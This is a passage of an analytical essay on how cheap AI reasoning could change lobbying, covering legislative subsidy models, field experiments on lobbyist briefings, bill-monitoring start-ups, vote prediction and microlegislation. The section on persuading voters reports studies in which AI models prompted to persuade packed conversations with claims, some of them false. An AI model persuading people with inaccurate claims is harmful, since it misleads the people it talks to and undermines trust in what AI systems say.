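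The model rests on five assumptions. Influencing a bill takes work, except for casting the final vote. Legislators and their staff are short of time. They care about several issues at once, and about some more than others. Lobbyists are specialists, so they know more about their issue and have more time for it than legislators and their staff do.

Suppose an office has *T* hours of staff time. It spends *x* of them on clean air and the rest on other issues, and a lobbyist adds *g* hours on clean air. Progress on clean air (*A*) and on everything else (*O*) is then

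*A* = *r*(*x* + *g*)

*O* = *T* − *x*

where *r* is how much an hour of work on clean air achieves. The legislator chooses *x* to make (*O*^ρ + (*wA*)^ρ)^(1/ρ) as large as possible. Here *w* is the weight she gives to clean air, and ρ, which is below 1, determines how readily she gives up progress on one issue for progress on another. Economists usually express that readiness as σ = 1/(1 − ρ), the elasticity of substitution. The combinations of *A* and *O* that the office can afford form its budget line. The lobbyist's help moves the line outwards and leaves *w* and σ, the legislator's preferences, where they were.

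Suppose an office has 100 staff hours a week and spends 20 of them on clean air, and let *r* be 1. A lobbyist then does 10 hours of clean air work regardless of what the office does, which Hall and Deardorff call a simple grant. The office now has, in effect, 110 hours. In the model it divides them in the old proportions, so clean air gets 22 hours and everything else gets 88. The lobbyist gave 10 hours, but clean air gained only 2 because the office moved 8 of its own hours to other issues. If the office had already been spending 60 hours on clean air, the same grant would have raised that to 66, a gain of 6. This is why the theory predicts that lobbyists will give the most help to their strongest allies.

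Hall and Deardorff think real lobbying is closer to a matching grant, where the help grows with the office's own effort. A draft amendment is useless until somebody in the office takes it up, and only a legislator can introduce it or call in favours from colleagues. If the lobbyist does one hour of work for every two the office puts in, the result depends on σ.

| Kind of help | Office's hours on clean air | Lobbyist's hours | Total on clean air | Everything else |
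|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Simple grant | 12 | 10 | 22 | 88 |
| Matching grant, σ = 0.5 | 17 | 8 | 25 | 83 |
| Matching grant, σ = 1 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Matching grant, σ = 2 | 27 | 14 | 41 | 73 |

If the legislator switches easily between issues, 14 hours of help roughly double the total work on clean air, because her own office also raises its hours from 20 to 27 by taking time from its other work.

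In Hall and Deardorff's model, a lobbyist has no reason to approach an opponent. An office that wants weaker rules has no use for research on how to strengthen them, and the lobbyist has no practical way to reduce its staff time. Undecided legislators are poor targets too, because they spend little time on the issue. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try persuasion only when a legislator's preference is weak, a public vote is likely and its result is in doubt. The cloture votes on the GENIUS Act met all three conditions, but most decisions on most bills don't. Even before a close vote, a lobbyist may do better to tell friendly senators who is wavering and why, and let them talk to their colleagues.

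Hall and Deardorff built the model to explain patterns that others had already found, so its fit with those patterns is only weak evidence for it. Because the model also treats legislators' preferences as fixed, it cannot explain how a legislator became an ally. A lobbyist's research may have convinced her ten years ago.

### What free analysis would multiply

If the model is roughly right, automated analysis would help existing allies get much more done but create few new allies. The size of the gain depends on how much of the work only the office can do. Suppose an office has 30 hours a month for one issue, and each amendment takes ten hours of research and drafting plus five hours of negotiating with committee staff and finding cosponsors. The office can manage two amendments if it does everything itself. If an outsider used AI to do the research and drafting, the office could manage six.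 Even a much better AI system would not raise that number, because negotiating and finding cosponsors for six amendments would take the office all 30 hours.

A group's gains would also depend on which legislators are its allies. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to favour the most productive offices, such as those of committee leaders, who have more professional staff and more control over the agenda. A group whose only allies are new members of the minority party would get much less from the same analysis.

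Part of the theory supports the levelling view. Congressional offices regularly ask like-minded lobbyists for help, and many public-interest groups with no donations to offer get a good deal of access. Such access would be rare if legislators mainly wanted donations. These groups offer credible research, and cheap analysis would let a small group offer much more of it. Business groups could do the same, and Hall and Deardorff note that business already dominates federal lobbying.

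Every hour an office adds to one issue has to come from another. In the last row of the table, the office's other work falls from 80 hours to 73. The seven lost hours would probably have gone to something low on the list of priorities, and the legislator may never know what it was. Hall and Deardorff conclude that lobbying can make representation less equal without any legislator doing anything wrong. Cheaper analysis would strengthen that effect if some groups could offer much more of it than others.

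### When legislators can't afford to find out

Ellis and Groll (2018), in *Strategic Legislative Subsidies*, instead assume that there is a correct policy, which every policymaker would choose if they knew what it was. Policymakers differ in their initial beliefs and in how much they care about getting the issue right. Information can therefore turn an opponent into a supporter.

The policymaker starts with some probability that a reform is right. Passing it is costly, because somebody has to draft it and assemble a majority. She goes ahead only if her final probability is at least

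1/2 + *c*/(2α)

where *c* is the cost of passing the reform and α is how much she values making the right choice. If *c* is a fifth of α, she has to be 60 percent sure. Suppose she starts at 40 percent and a lobbyist brings a favourable study. If she thinks such studies are right 80 percent of the time, her probability rises to 73 percent and she supports the reform. If she thinks they are right only 60 percent of the time, it rises to 50 percent and she doesn't. In this model a lobbyist's credibility has the same effect as the accuracy of the research, so better analysis from a source she distrusts may change nothing.

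Ellis and Groll then ask what happens when the policymaker can afford to research the question or to pass the reform, but not both. In the model, she does research over a wider range of starting beliefs than if she could afford both, because she knows that if the answer favours the lobby, the lobby will help to pay for the reform. The lobby therefore ends up subsidising policymakers who were not its allies at the start. An outsider who saw the payments and the change of position might suspect a bribe, even though the research had changed the policymaker's mind.

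A lobby can also gain when a policymaker stays uninformed. If she has a tight budget and already leans towards the reform the lobby wants, more research can only put her support at risk. A lobby whose own budget is also tight may deliberately spend money on a weak study so that it has too little left to subsidise the reform. The policymaker then cannot afford both to investigate for herself and to pass the reform.

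In the basic version of the model, where nobody is short of resources, a policymaker is willing to investigate more questions when research takes fewer resources. *c* does not change, because a majority is as hard to assemble as before. The model has only one lobby, so nobody presents opposing research. It also assumes that everyone would accept the correct policy. This is reasonable for a question like whether a clause contains a mistake, but the banks and the crypto exchanges would still want different laws if they agreed on every fact.

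### Four experiments in which expertise changed nothing

In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested whether expertise persuades legislators. Between March 2016 and March 2018, they ran four field experiments with three lobbyists, on measures the lobbyists were already working on. They randomly chose which legislators would get the lobbyist's information, so any later difference between the groups would be due to either the information or chance.

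The first experiment took place in the lower house of a southern state, where legislators are part-time and have few staff. The lobbyist, a disabled veteran who had once interned there, visited one random group of legislators in their offices and explained bills to help veterans. A staffer for the legislature's bipartisan veterans' caucus gave the same information to a different random group. The researchers recorded which legislators cosponsored each bill, which is a public sign of support.

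The other experiments took place in a northern state with a well-staffed, year-round legislature. In two of them, a private college's in-house lobbyist sent a one-page research report on a budget item. The lobbyist used email in 2016 and both email and post in 2017. In the last experiment, the president of an association of colleges emailed forecasts of the economic benefits of its members' campuses. The lobbyists asked legislators to tweet their support, and the researchers counted the tweets.

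| Source of the information | Support without it | Support with it | Adjusted effect (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' advocate | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 | −5.3 to 2.9 |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 | −4.1 to 1.3 |
| College lobbyist, 2017 | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 | −4.2 to 2.4 |
| Association president | 0% | 0% | 0.0 | None, as nobody tweeted |
| Caucus staffer | 16.3% | 26.7% | 4.0 | −2.1 to 10.1 |

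None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. The intervals here, which extend about two of Camp and colleagues' reported standard errors either side of each estimate, rule out gains of more than about three percentage points. But tweets were so rare that a one-point gain would have increased them by a third, and the experiments could easily have missed a gain of that size.

In their abstract, Camp and colleagues contrast these results with the staffer's information, which they call influential. The raw gap was ten points, but two bills that were popular anyway happened to fall more often into the staffer's group. Adjusting for this reduces the effect to 4.0 points, with an interval that includes zero. On its own, this experiment doesn't establish that the staffer persuaded anyone or did better than the advocate.

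The experiments also tested a kind of lobbying that Hall and Deardorff expect to fail. The researchers assigned legislators at random, whether or not they cared about the issue. In 2016 they left out a few party leaders because the college lobbyist had to be sure of reaching them, and in 2018 they left out the leaders of the chambers and of key committees. The help of these legislators may well have mattered most. The measures were also largely written before the experiments began, so a lobbyist could no longer help shape them. The results are good evidence that a fact sheet won't persuade large numbers of legislators to support a finished proposal. They are little evidence of what the same lobbyist could have achieved by drafting a clause for a committee chair six months earlier.

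### The same kind of briefing from a member of staff

An earlier experiment in the southern legislature gives better evidence on staff. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) describes working as the veterans' caucus intern and briefing 76 legislators one by one. Each legislator heard about four of the 16 bills, chosen at random. For each bill, Zelizer handed out a one-page report covering the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost.

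Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills they had heard about and 8.1 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between bills and between legislators, the effect of hearing about a bill was 5.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 1.6 to 8.4. Briefings may also have reduced support for one bill, which contained a serious drafting error. Legislators who heard about the bill were about 16 points less likely to cosponsor it and 17 points less likely to vote for it. This result is less reliable because Zelizer picked out the bill after the fact.

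The briefings worked mainly on legislators who were already inclined to agree. Zelizer measured that inclination by how often each legislator had cosponsored the same sponsor's other bills. Among legislators with average scores, briefings raised cosponsorship from 5.1 to 10.7 percent, but among those with low scores they made little difference. A follow-up study found that legislators who shared an office with someone who had heard the briefing responded nearly 80 percent as strongly as if they had heard it themselves.

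Unlike the college lobbyist's reports, Zelizer's briefings covered a subject, veterans' bills, on which legislators had hardly any other source of information. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and the legislature had closed its joint committee on veterans' affairs. After the committee closed, the share of veterans' bills that the median House member cosponsored fell from 12.5 to 4.7 percent. Other things may have changed at the same time, but the fall is consistent with the idea that legislators are less likely to cosponsor a bill when nobody explains it to them.

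That cannot explain why the veterans' advocate failed, because he worked in the same legislature, on the same issue and in person. The obvious remaining difference is that he was campaigning for a cause, while the caucus staffer worked for the members and the caucus had not endorsed the bills. The staff estimates from the two experiments, 5.0 and 4.0 points, are close, and both are above the top of the advocate's interval. The intervals still overlap, so this explanation is reasonable but not firmly established.

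*Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee 2020) summarises an experiment by Carey Doberstein that also suggests the source of research affects how credible readers find it. Doberstein gave research summaries to 1,108 government staff, half of whom saw randomly assigned authors and institutions. When academic research carried the name of a left-wing think tank, the odds that staff rated it as more credible fell by 68 percent. When a right-wing think tank's work carried the name of a university, the odds nearly quadrupled. The participants were government staff, but legislators' aides have similar reasons for caution.

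Some kinds of information may work better than expertise. Magee also describes a study in which Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals and sent the results for each district to a random half of the state's legislators. Those who got the results voted much more in line with local opinion than the others, whose votes were almost unrelated to it. Unlike a policy brief, a survey of that size is expensive mainly because thousands of people have to answer it. AI can write the questions and analyse the replies, but it can't replace the respondents.

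### Voters are easier to persuade

Information from AI has been very persuasive in experiments with ordinary citizens. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, most of which were prompted to persuade them. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted about nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

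The researchers tried eight strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. Packing the conversation with facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional factual claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point in total. For one model, at least 36 percent of the effect remained a month later.

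*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports that dialogues with AI significantly shifted voters' preferences before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The effects were larger than those typical of video advertisements. According to *Weaponising AI* (Olejnik, 2026), the model was less persuasive when the researchers told it to avoid factual claims. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so it is unclear how well the results would hold in a real campaign.

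A model that can move a voter by ten points may not be able to do the same to a senator. The voters were alone with the model and had agreed to talk to it, whereas a senator has aides who can check a claim, party leaders who want a particular vote, and opposing lobbyists who will say what the first lobbyist left out. Hackenburg and colleagues also found conversations 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message, and a lobbyist's memo is much more like the message. Many legislators' votes are hard to change because several pressures already point the same way, and a legislator whose support rises from 20 to 30 on a 100-point scale will still vote no.

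The method that worked best would also be risky for a lobbyist, because the techniques that made the models more persuasive made them less accurate. A voter may never find out that three of the 25 claims in a conversation were false, but a committee's staff might, and they soon stop returning calls from a lobbyist known for false claims.

Legislators can still be influenced despite these protections. Young aides handle subjects they have never studied, and an obscure clause may have no party position and no opposing lobbyist. An aide who asks a general chatbot to explain such a clause is in much the same position as the voters in the experiments, so the voter studies may be a better guide here than the senator's many protections would suggest.

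### Text that legislators copy

Legislators often have too little time to read what they pass. In 1971 a member of the Texas House, as a prank, proposed a resolution honouring Albert DeSalvo, known as the Boston Strangler, for his work in "population control and applied psychology". Zelizer reports that the House passed it unanimously and without debate.

Finished text from a lobbyist is valuable under that sort of pressure. Ellis and Groll describe two cases in Congress. Citigroup's lobbyists gave the House Financial Services Committee two paragraphs that made up 70 lines of an 85-line bill. The committee changed two words, for grammar. Lobbyists for the biotechnology company Genentech gave talking points to 42 House members, half from each party, who put them into the official record with few or no changes.

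A model bill takes the same approach further. An outside group writes one text and offers it to legislators in many states, who adapt it to local law. Part-time legislators with few staff have the most reason to accept, because they don't have time to write a bill themselves. Ellis and Groll's examples make that plausible but don't prove it, because they come from Congress, where House members had an average of 16 staff in 2009, and don't compare thinly staffed offices with better-staffed ones. Legislators short of staff may also turn to party leaders for guidance, as other research they cite has found.

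Copying doesn't prove that a lobbyist changed the outcome, either. The committee may have wanted much the same law as Citigroup and copied its draft to save effort. But even when both want a bill, they may want different details, and whoever writes the first draft chooses those details. This matters most for microlegislation, small changes to legal text that serve a narrow interest and are hard for others to notice. A legislator may sincerely support a bill without knowing what one of its definitions does.

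Copying a model bill already cost almost nothing. Adapting it to fifty states' legal codes and rewriting it after each round of amendments was expensive, but current AI systems can do much of that work. A legislator in each state would still have to agree to introduce the bill, and every draft would add to the work of the legislature's own lawyers.

### How much cheaper, and how much influence

Analysis and drafting are limited mainly by the thinking they require, but information as a whole is only partly limited by it. If thinking makes up 80 percent of the cost of a policy brief, and data and a lawyer's final check make up the rest, eliminating the cost of thinking would let a group produce five times as many briefs on the same budget. Surveys would become only slightly cheaper, as would political intelligence, because a private count of likely votes depends on what legislators tell people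 they trust.

The effect on legislation would be much smaller than the fall in price. Zelizer's result gives a rough idea of the effect of good information under favourable conditions. If every member of a 99-member house heard a neutral briefing on a bill, a five-point effect would add about five cosponsors. That could help a neglected bill get started but would rarely settle a close vote. The best estimate is that the same facts from an advocate would add no cosponsors.

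Help for allies could matter more, although the evidence for it is less direct. Lerner (2020) reviewed the research in *Informational Lobbying* and was 85 percent confident that informational lobbying can change policy. Camp and colleagues later tested persuasion at a late stage, after drafting and committee work, so their results are not a strong reason to lower that figure. An ally who prepares six amendments instead of two has a better chance of changing a bill, particularly if she sits on the committee handling it.

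A large bank already has analysts and can hire more, so cheap analysis would save it money and let it follow more bills. A small charity that has the support of three state legislators but nobody to write for them could gain much more, because it might go from offering them no usable text to offering as much as their offices can handle.

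## Targeting and timing

A charity that can give its three friendly legislators all the draft text they can use still has to decide which bill to amend, which legislator to ask, and how soon. To do this, it has to predict which bills will move, whose vote or amendment will be decisive, what a change of wording would do, and how long the text can still be changed. AI should help a lot when the evidence is in public records, and much less when it is private, such as something a committee chair told a friend.

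### Reading every bill

Lobbyists have to notice a bill before they can target it, and Groll and Ellis report that monitoring already takes up more than 40 percent of their working time. Data Science for Social Good's *Tracing Policy Ideas From Lobbyists Through State Legislatures* counts over 45,000 state bills a year, and YesPress' *Fed10 Turned Lobbying Into Software* (2026) puts the total for the states and Congress at well over 100,000 in a busy year.

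Lobbyists concentrate on a small share of issues. Baumgartner and Leech found that the busiest 5 percent of issues in Washington drew more than 45 percent of the lobbying, while the quietest half drew less than 3 percent. The average issue in the busiest group therefore drew more than 150 times as much lobbying as the average issue in the quietest half. Some issues are quiet because nothing is at stake, but others probably are because nobody has paid for the time needed to find out. Cheap automated reading would make the most difference on those issues.

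*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay 2023) is the best-known early test of whether a language model could do this reading, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Nay gave OpenAI's models the title, subjects and official summary of a bill in Congress, along with a company's description of its business from its annual regulatory filing. The task was to predict whether the bill might affect the company, with an explanation and a confidence level. In most of the 485 test pairs, the bill was irrelevant to the company, so always answering no would have been right 70.9 percent of the time.

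The newest model, text-davinci-003, scored 75.1 percent, and the version before it scored 52.2 percent. The new model got about 20 more pairs right than always answering no would have, and its predecessor got about 90 fewer. The new model's stated confidence was above 90 percent on 433 of the 485 pairs, but only 79 percent of those answers were right. It was therefore overconfident, though Nay called it relatively well calibrated.

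The model then wrote to the sponsor of each bill that seemed relevant. One letter, on behalf of the drug company Alkermes, was about a bill that would require the government to negotiate drug prices for older Americans. The model correctly identified the bill as relevant to Alkermes, but wrote a letter supporting it. Nay then added instructions saying that the company wanted profits and disliked regulation, and that the letter should give broader reasons for its requests. The second letter asked for negotiated prices to reflect the cost of research and manufacturing. The model could write a decent letter in early 2023, but Nay had to include the company's goals in the instructions.

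Nay expected better results from models with more information, such as a bill's full text and a company's internal data. Current systems can use both. But even a much more accurate system can produce many false alarms, because few bills matter to any one company. Suppose 200 out of 100,000 bills affect a company, and a system catches 95 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the rest. It will flag 190 bills that matter and 4,990 that don't. An employee who spent fifteen minutes on each flagged bill would need almost 1,300 hours.

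A second AI reading with the same error rates would cut the false alarms to about 250 but miss about ten more important bills, as long as its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Checking everything twice was too expensive when people did the reading, but it is cheap now. The calculation also shows why a single accuracy figure is a poor way to judge a monitoring service, since a client needs to know both how many important bills it misses and how many unimportant ones it flags.

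Several start-ups sell such services. Fed10, a five-person company that went through the start-up programme Y Combinator in winter 2026, says its AI agents read every bill in Congress and all 50 state legislatures. YesPress reports that the agents also decide whether each bill threatens or helps a client, draft an amendment, and list whom to call and what to say. Altss' *Fed10* repeats the company's pitch that the agents do in seconds what takes a $500-an-hour policy consultant days. Fed10 says it found a bill that would have cost one client $10 million a year.

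These are sales claims, and some are easier to believe than others. Current models can certainly read that many bills and draft amendments to them. But when one expensive bill is caught, the client still doesn't know how many others were missed. The list of people to call is the hardest part to check, because a client who fails to get an amendment will rarely know whether a different call would have worked.

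Another Y Combinator company, Locke, combines AI agents with its own human lobbyists. Y Combinator's *Locke* says that the company's annualized revenue had passed $500,000 six weeks after a quiet launch, and that the company hopes for a future where government support depends on "what you make, not who you know". Its use of human lobbyists suggests that clients still want a person to present their case. Y Combinator's *Vulcan Technologies* describes a third firm, which sells its agents to governments and to the corporate teams that lobby them.

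### Whose vote is worth chasing

Once a group has found a bill, it has to decide whom to approach. Researchers have long predicted legislators' votes from past records, and the methods now work across countries. *Framework of Voting Prediction of Parliament Members* (Mizrahi, Berkovitz and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 5 million votes from Canada, Israel, Tunisia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its system combines each member's party and seniority with the content of the bill. It reached a precision of 78 to 85 percent on individual votes, depending on the country, and correctly predicted the overall result for 82 to 84 percent of bills.

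Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how useful a vote-predicting program is to a lobbyist, because most votes are easy to predict. Suppose a chamber has 100 members, of whom 90 always vote with their party and ten could go either way. A program that uses only party membership will get all 90 loyal members right and, by luck, about five of the others. It will be 95 percent accurate but worthless to a lobbyist. A program that gets eight of the ten undecided members right will be 98 percent accurate. The three-point gain comes entirely from the undecided members, whose votes are the ones a lobbyist needs help predicting.

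A vote-prediction system's mistakes can be more useful than its correct predictions. Among the votes their system got wrong, Mizrahi and colleagues found members who had broken with their own government, for example over Canada's carbon tax. A member who has defied the party once is a promising person to lobby before the next vote.

Predicting whether a bill will become law is harder, since most bills never get a vote. Roughly 6 percent of the bills introduced in Congress are enacted, so a program that always predicts failure is right about 94 percent of the time. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by averaging accuracy on bills that passed with accuracy on bills that failed, which gives such a program a score of 0.50.

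Researchers tested how well language models could predict the outcomes of 99 bills about AI, of which 38 had passed and 61 had failed. A model given only the text of each bill scored 0.80, while a rule based only on whether the bill was before the US Congress scored 0.86. Adding a dated list of earlier events, where one existed, raised the model's score to 0.89. A more elaborate system reached 0.96, but its models finished training after legislators had decided most of the bills, so their training data may have included some of the outcomes.

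The main models in these tests are now old, and newer ones would probably score higher. The pattern is still believable, because a bill's fate depends heavily on where it is in the legislative process and what has already happened to it, and much less on its text.

Le and colleagues also tested whether models could tell who would gain or lose from a policy, which is how a lobbyist finds allies. A small open model they had trained on earlier cases did much better than far larger models without that training. It scored 0.85 out of 1 at telling winners from losers when it knew who was affected, but only 0.62 at working out who was affected. An organisation could run a model of that size on a single good computer, so this part of targeting may become cheap for small groups as well as large ones.

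Simulating the politics was less successful. Le and colleagues had language models play organisations that proposed deals to one another, then replayed 121 accepted proposals in different forms. Without any proposal, the receiving model took the suggested action 5.8 percent of the time. A full persuasive pitch raised this to 35.5 percent, but just listing the action as an option raised it to 40.5 percent, so the arguments added nothing. A lobbyist who rehearsed on such a simulation would learn very little about which argument would work on a real senator.

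The GENIUS Act shows a different limit. Once nine Democrats had publicly withdrawn their support, anyone could identify the best targets from a newspaper. Knowing a week earlier that the nine were about to withdraw would have been much more valuable. Perhaps a good model could have predicted this from public statements and past votes, but the senators' aides and any lobbyist the senators had confided in knew more.

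### Small changes that few people notice

Lobbyists can work out whom to see about a famous bill without software. The political scientist Amy McKay found in *What do campaign contributions buy?* that health care lobbyists were especially likely to give money to members of the committees drafting the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, and to give it during the drafting. It is much harder to know which of a bill's thousands of details to change.

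McKay coined "microlegislation" for changes of this kind, which can look entirely public-spirited. Sanders and Schneier cite a 2013 Massachusetts bill that would have restricted the commercial use of schoolchildren's data. Privacy campaigners liked it, but it came from Microsoft lobbyists who wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms.

*Buying Amendments?* (McKay, 2019) studies the Affordable Care Act, which left an unusually good record of who had asked for what. Hundreds of groups wrote to the Senate Finance Committee in 2009 with requests, and committee members then offered 564 amendments. McKay compared the amendments with the requests of 866 groups, using plagiarism software among other methods to find shared wording. Her earlier *Fundraising for Favors?* (2018) reports that some of the language was identical. She then linked the matches to campaign contributions and records of fundraising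 events.

University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians* reports that contributions raised the predicted probability of a lobbying group getting an amendment it wanted from 7 to 26 percent. If a group or its lobbyists had hosted a fundraiser for a senator, the odds that the senator would offer something the group had asked for were at least three and a half times as high. Groups that gave to committee members had about 41 percent of their wishes met in the chair's draft of the bill, compared with 22 percent for groups that did not.

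These figures don't prove that the money bought the amendments. Groups tend to give to senators who already like them and who might have offered the amendments anyway, much as the theory of legislative subsidy would predict. But McKay compared donors with groups that lobbied the same people at the same time without giving, which makes the simplest version of that explanation less likely. Most of the amendments never became part of the bill, so getting one offered was often a small victory.

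Contributions predicted amendments better than they predicted votes and speeches, which are easier for the public to see, and they made more difference when legislators had no strong preference. McKay argues that money works best when a single legislator can deliver a private benefit without attracting bad publicity. A lobbyist can use these conditions to search for a detail that is worth a lot to the client, that hardly anyone else will notice, and that one friendly member can propose.

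That search takes a lot of thinking. If a 600-page bill, about the length of the Clarity Act, had two operative clauses on each page, a trade association with 50 member companies would have to compare 1,200 clauses with 50 businesses, or make 60,000 comparisons. At ten minutes each, these would take 10,000 hours, or about a year for five people. Congress might well have rewritten the bill by then. Clauses also affect one another, as when a definition on page 12 changes the meaning of a tax on page 480, and 1,200 clauses form more than 700,000 pairs.

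Nobody makes all 60,000 comparisons by hand. Lobbyists rely on experience to guess which pages matter, and they miss the rest. If an AI system made every comparison and passed on the most promising 1 percent, people could check those 600 in 100 hours. The association could repeat the exercise after each round of amendments. The work is limited almost entirely by the capacity to read and reason, perhaps more than any other task in lobbying, because the bill is public and the companies know their own businesses.

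A group that finds a profitable change to the law still needs a member of Congress to propose it, and the proposal has to pass legal review. AI has already added to the work of the House's Legislative Counsel office. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting, quotes an adviser to the office who said that fixing an AI-drafted bill takes longer than writing one from scratch. Typical mistakes include confusing a tax credit with a deduction, citing the wrong statute, and defining "state" in a way that leaves out Washington, DC.

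Some of this reflects hurried staff using general chatbots rather than the best that AI can do, and a system that can check against the whole legal code should rarely cite the wrong statute. The feared surge in requests also hasn't fully arrived. The office received 23,239 requests in the first 13 months of the current Congress, only 5.7 percent more than in the same period of the previous one. But that was already about 23 a month for each of its 78 attorneys, more than half of whom have been there for less than ten years. If outside groups start finding ten times as many clauses to change, the office will clearly become a bottleneck.

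Automated reasoning would probably reduce the cost of targeting more than that of any other lever, because monitoring, finding useful clauses and mapping likely allies all use public information and take a lot of skilled time. Predicting what an undecided member will do only partly fits this description, since the best evidence is often private. Nobody seems to have measured whether groups with AI choose better targets, so this judgement rests more on the nature of the work than on results.

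### Seeing an opening before it comes

Good timing is harder to automate, partly because there is usually no opportunity to exploit. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) studied a random sample of 98 issues on which people were lobbying the federal government. These issues involved 214 competing sides and 2,221 important participants, about 40 percent of them government officials (Baumgartner, 2008, lecture). The team interviewed more than 300 people and followed the issues for four years to see who won, according to the University of North Carolina magazine *Endeavors*.

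Sixty percent of the campaigns failed to change policy, according to the publisher's summary on Chicago Reference, which describes a tremendous bias in favour of existing arrangements. A review for the Cato Institute adds that groups defending current policy often didn't need to mobilise. The work covers Washington around 2000, and Congress has become more polarised since, which if anything should make change harder.

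A lobbyist who always predicts that nothing will happen will usually be right, but will miss every opportunity. The political scientist John Kingdon calls these opportunities policy windows. In his theory, problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop separately, and a new policy becomes possible when all three come together, which happens briefly and not very often. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that a crisis or accident can open a window from outside. So can policy entrepreneurs, people such as lobbyists or academics who promote a solution and look for chances to get it onto the agenda.

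Foreseeing a window is very different from creating one. Some windows are easy to foresee because they open on a known date, when a budget is due or an old law expires. Others depend on events such as a bank failure or a resignation. AI now has an impressive record at forecasting events in general. The forecasting platform Metaculus has regularly compared a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores, where zero would be a tie and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

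| Period | Bots' average score per question against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a separate test, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville says the bots are now close to human performance. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

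Wilson found that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The choice of system also matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A group that buys an average forecasting tool may get much worse forecasts than the headline result suggests.

"Will the committee mark up this bill by the end of March?" is much like the questions in these forecasting contests, because it has a deadline and a clear answer, and there is no obvious reason AI should be bad at it. However, the committee chair may already know the answer, whereas nobody yet knows the answer to many contest questions. A well-connected lobbyist who can call the chair's office will therefore often predict the outcome better than the best human or AI forecaster.

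AI may help more with timing by making it easier to prepare in advance than by improving forecasts. Attention moves on quickly, so a group that starts drafting when a crisis breaks may finish after the policy window has closed. *Policy Windows*, a set of notes on Kingdon's theory, quotes Winkel and Leipold's argument that advocates have to prepare their case before a window opens.

Suppose a group thinks there is a 5 percent chance in any year of a banking scandal that would make its favourite reform possible. If the scandal happened, having a proposal ready would be worth $500,000 to the group, after allowing for the chance that the reform fails anyway. Keeping a proposal ready for a year is therefore worth $25,000, so a sensible group wouldn't do it for $60,000 but would if AI cut the cost to $6,000. For the original $60,000, it could then keep proposals ready for ten unrelated events,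 each with a 5 percent chance of happening. There would be a 40 percent chance that at least one of them happened in a given year, and the group wouldn't need to predict which.

### What an early warning can't change

Fed10's founders say they started the company after losing a bill in Nevada. The consultants they were paying to look after it missed a last-minute change by a committee, and the bill was dead by the time anyone noticed. An AI system might have flagged the change within minutes, but the founders would still have needed a committee member willing to reopen the question that same afternoon.

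Committee chairs and party leaders mostly decide which bills move forward, and they have a limited number of days to schedule them. Supporters of the GENIUS Act knew that the tax bill was coming, but knowing this didn't give them another week on the floor. A committee with room for twenty bills before the summer still has room for only twenty if four hundred groups know the exact date of every meeting.

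The best evidence that setting the agenda matters comes from states where lobbyists must declare their position on each bill. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) used these declarations from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, and found that lobbying strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda but did not appear to win votes on the committees that handled the bills. This is a correlation, and groups may lobby for bills that were going to advance anyway. It still suggests that the person worth convincing is usually whoever sets the schedule, and that a forecast of how the other members would vote can be irrelevant. Control of the agenda may be even more concentrated outside the United States. In Britain, for example, the government controls most of the House of Commons' timetable.

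Creating an opening means persuading those people to spend scarce time on one subject instead of another. Research can help, particularly if it shows that a problem is urgent or that a bill has the votes to pass. Mostly, though, it takes allies, public pressure or a crisis, and better reasoning by AI can't make any of these easier to get. Because timing is only partly limited by cognition, automation would make openings much easier to foresee and prepare for but would do little to create more of them.

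Cheap monitoring would probably help a bill's opponents more than its supporters. Butler and Miller found that lobbying predicted outcomes best when it opposed a bill. Supporters have to get a bill through every stage before the session ends, whereas an opponent who hears about it early enough may only need to persuade one committee chair to leave it off the agenda. If every threatened group gets an early warning, more bills may die before a vote.

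## Access to legislators and their staff

To keep a bill off the agenda, an opponent still has to make the case to the committee chair or an aide the chair listens to. Liu (2022), in *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, notes that access has little value in itself. Groups want it because it lets them influence what officials do next, starting with how they draft and amend bills. AI can make requesting a meeting almost effortless, but it doesn't give the chair any more time.

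### More requests for the same hours

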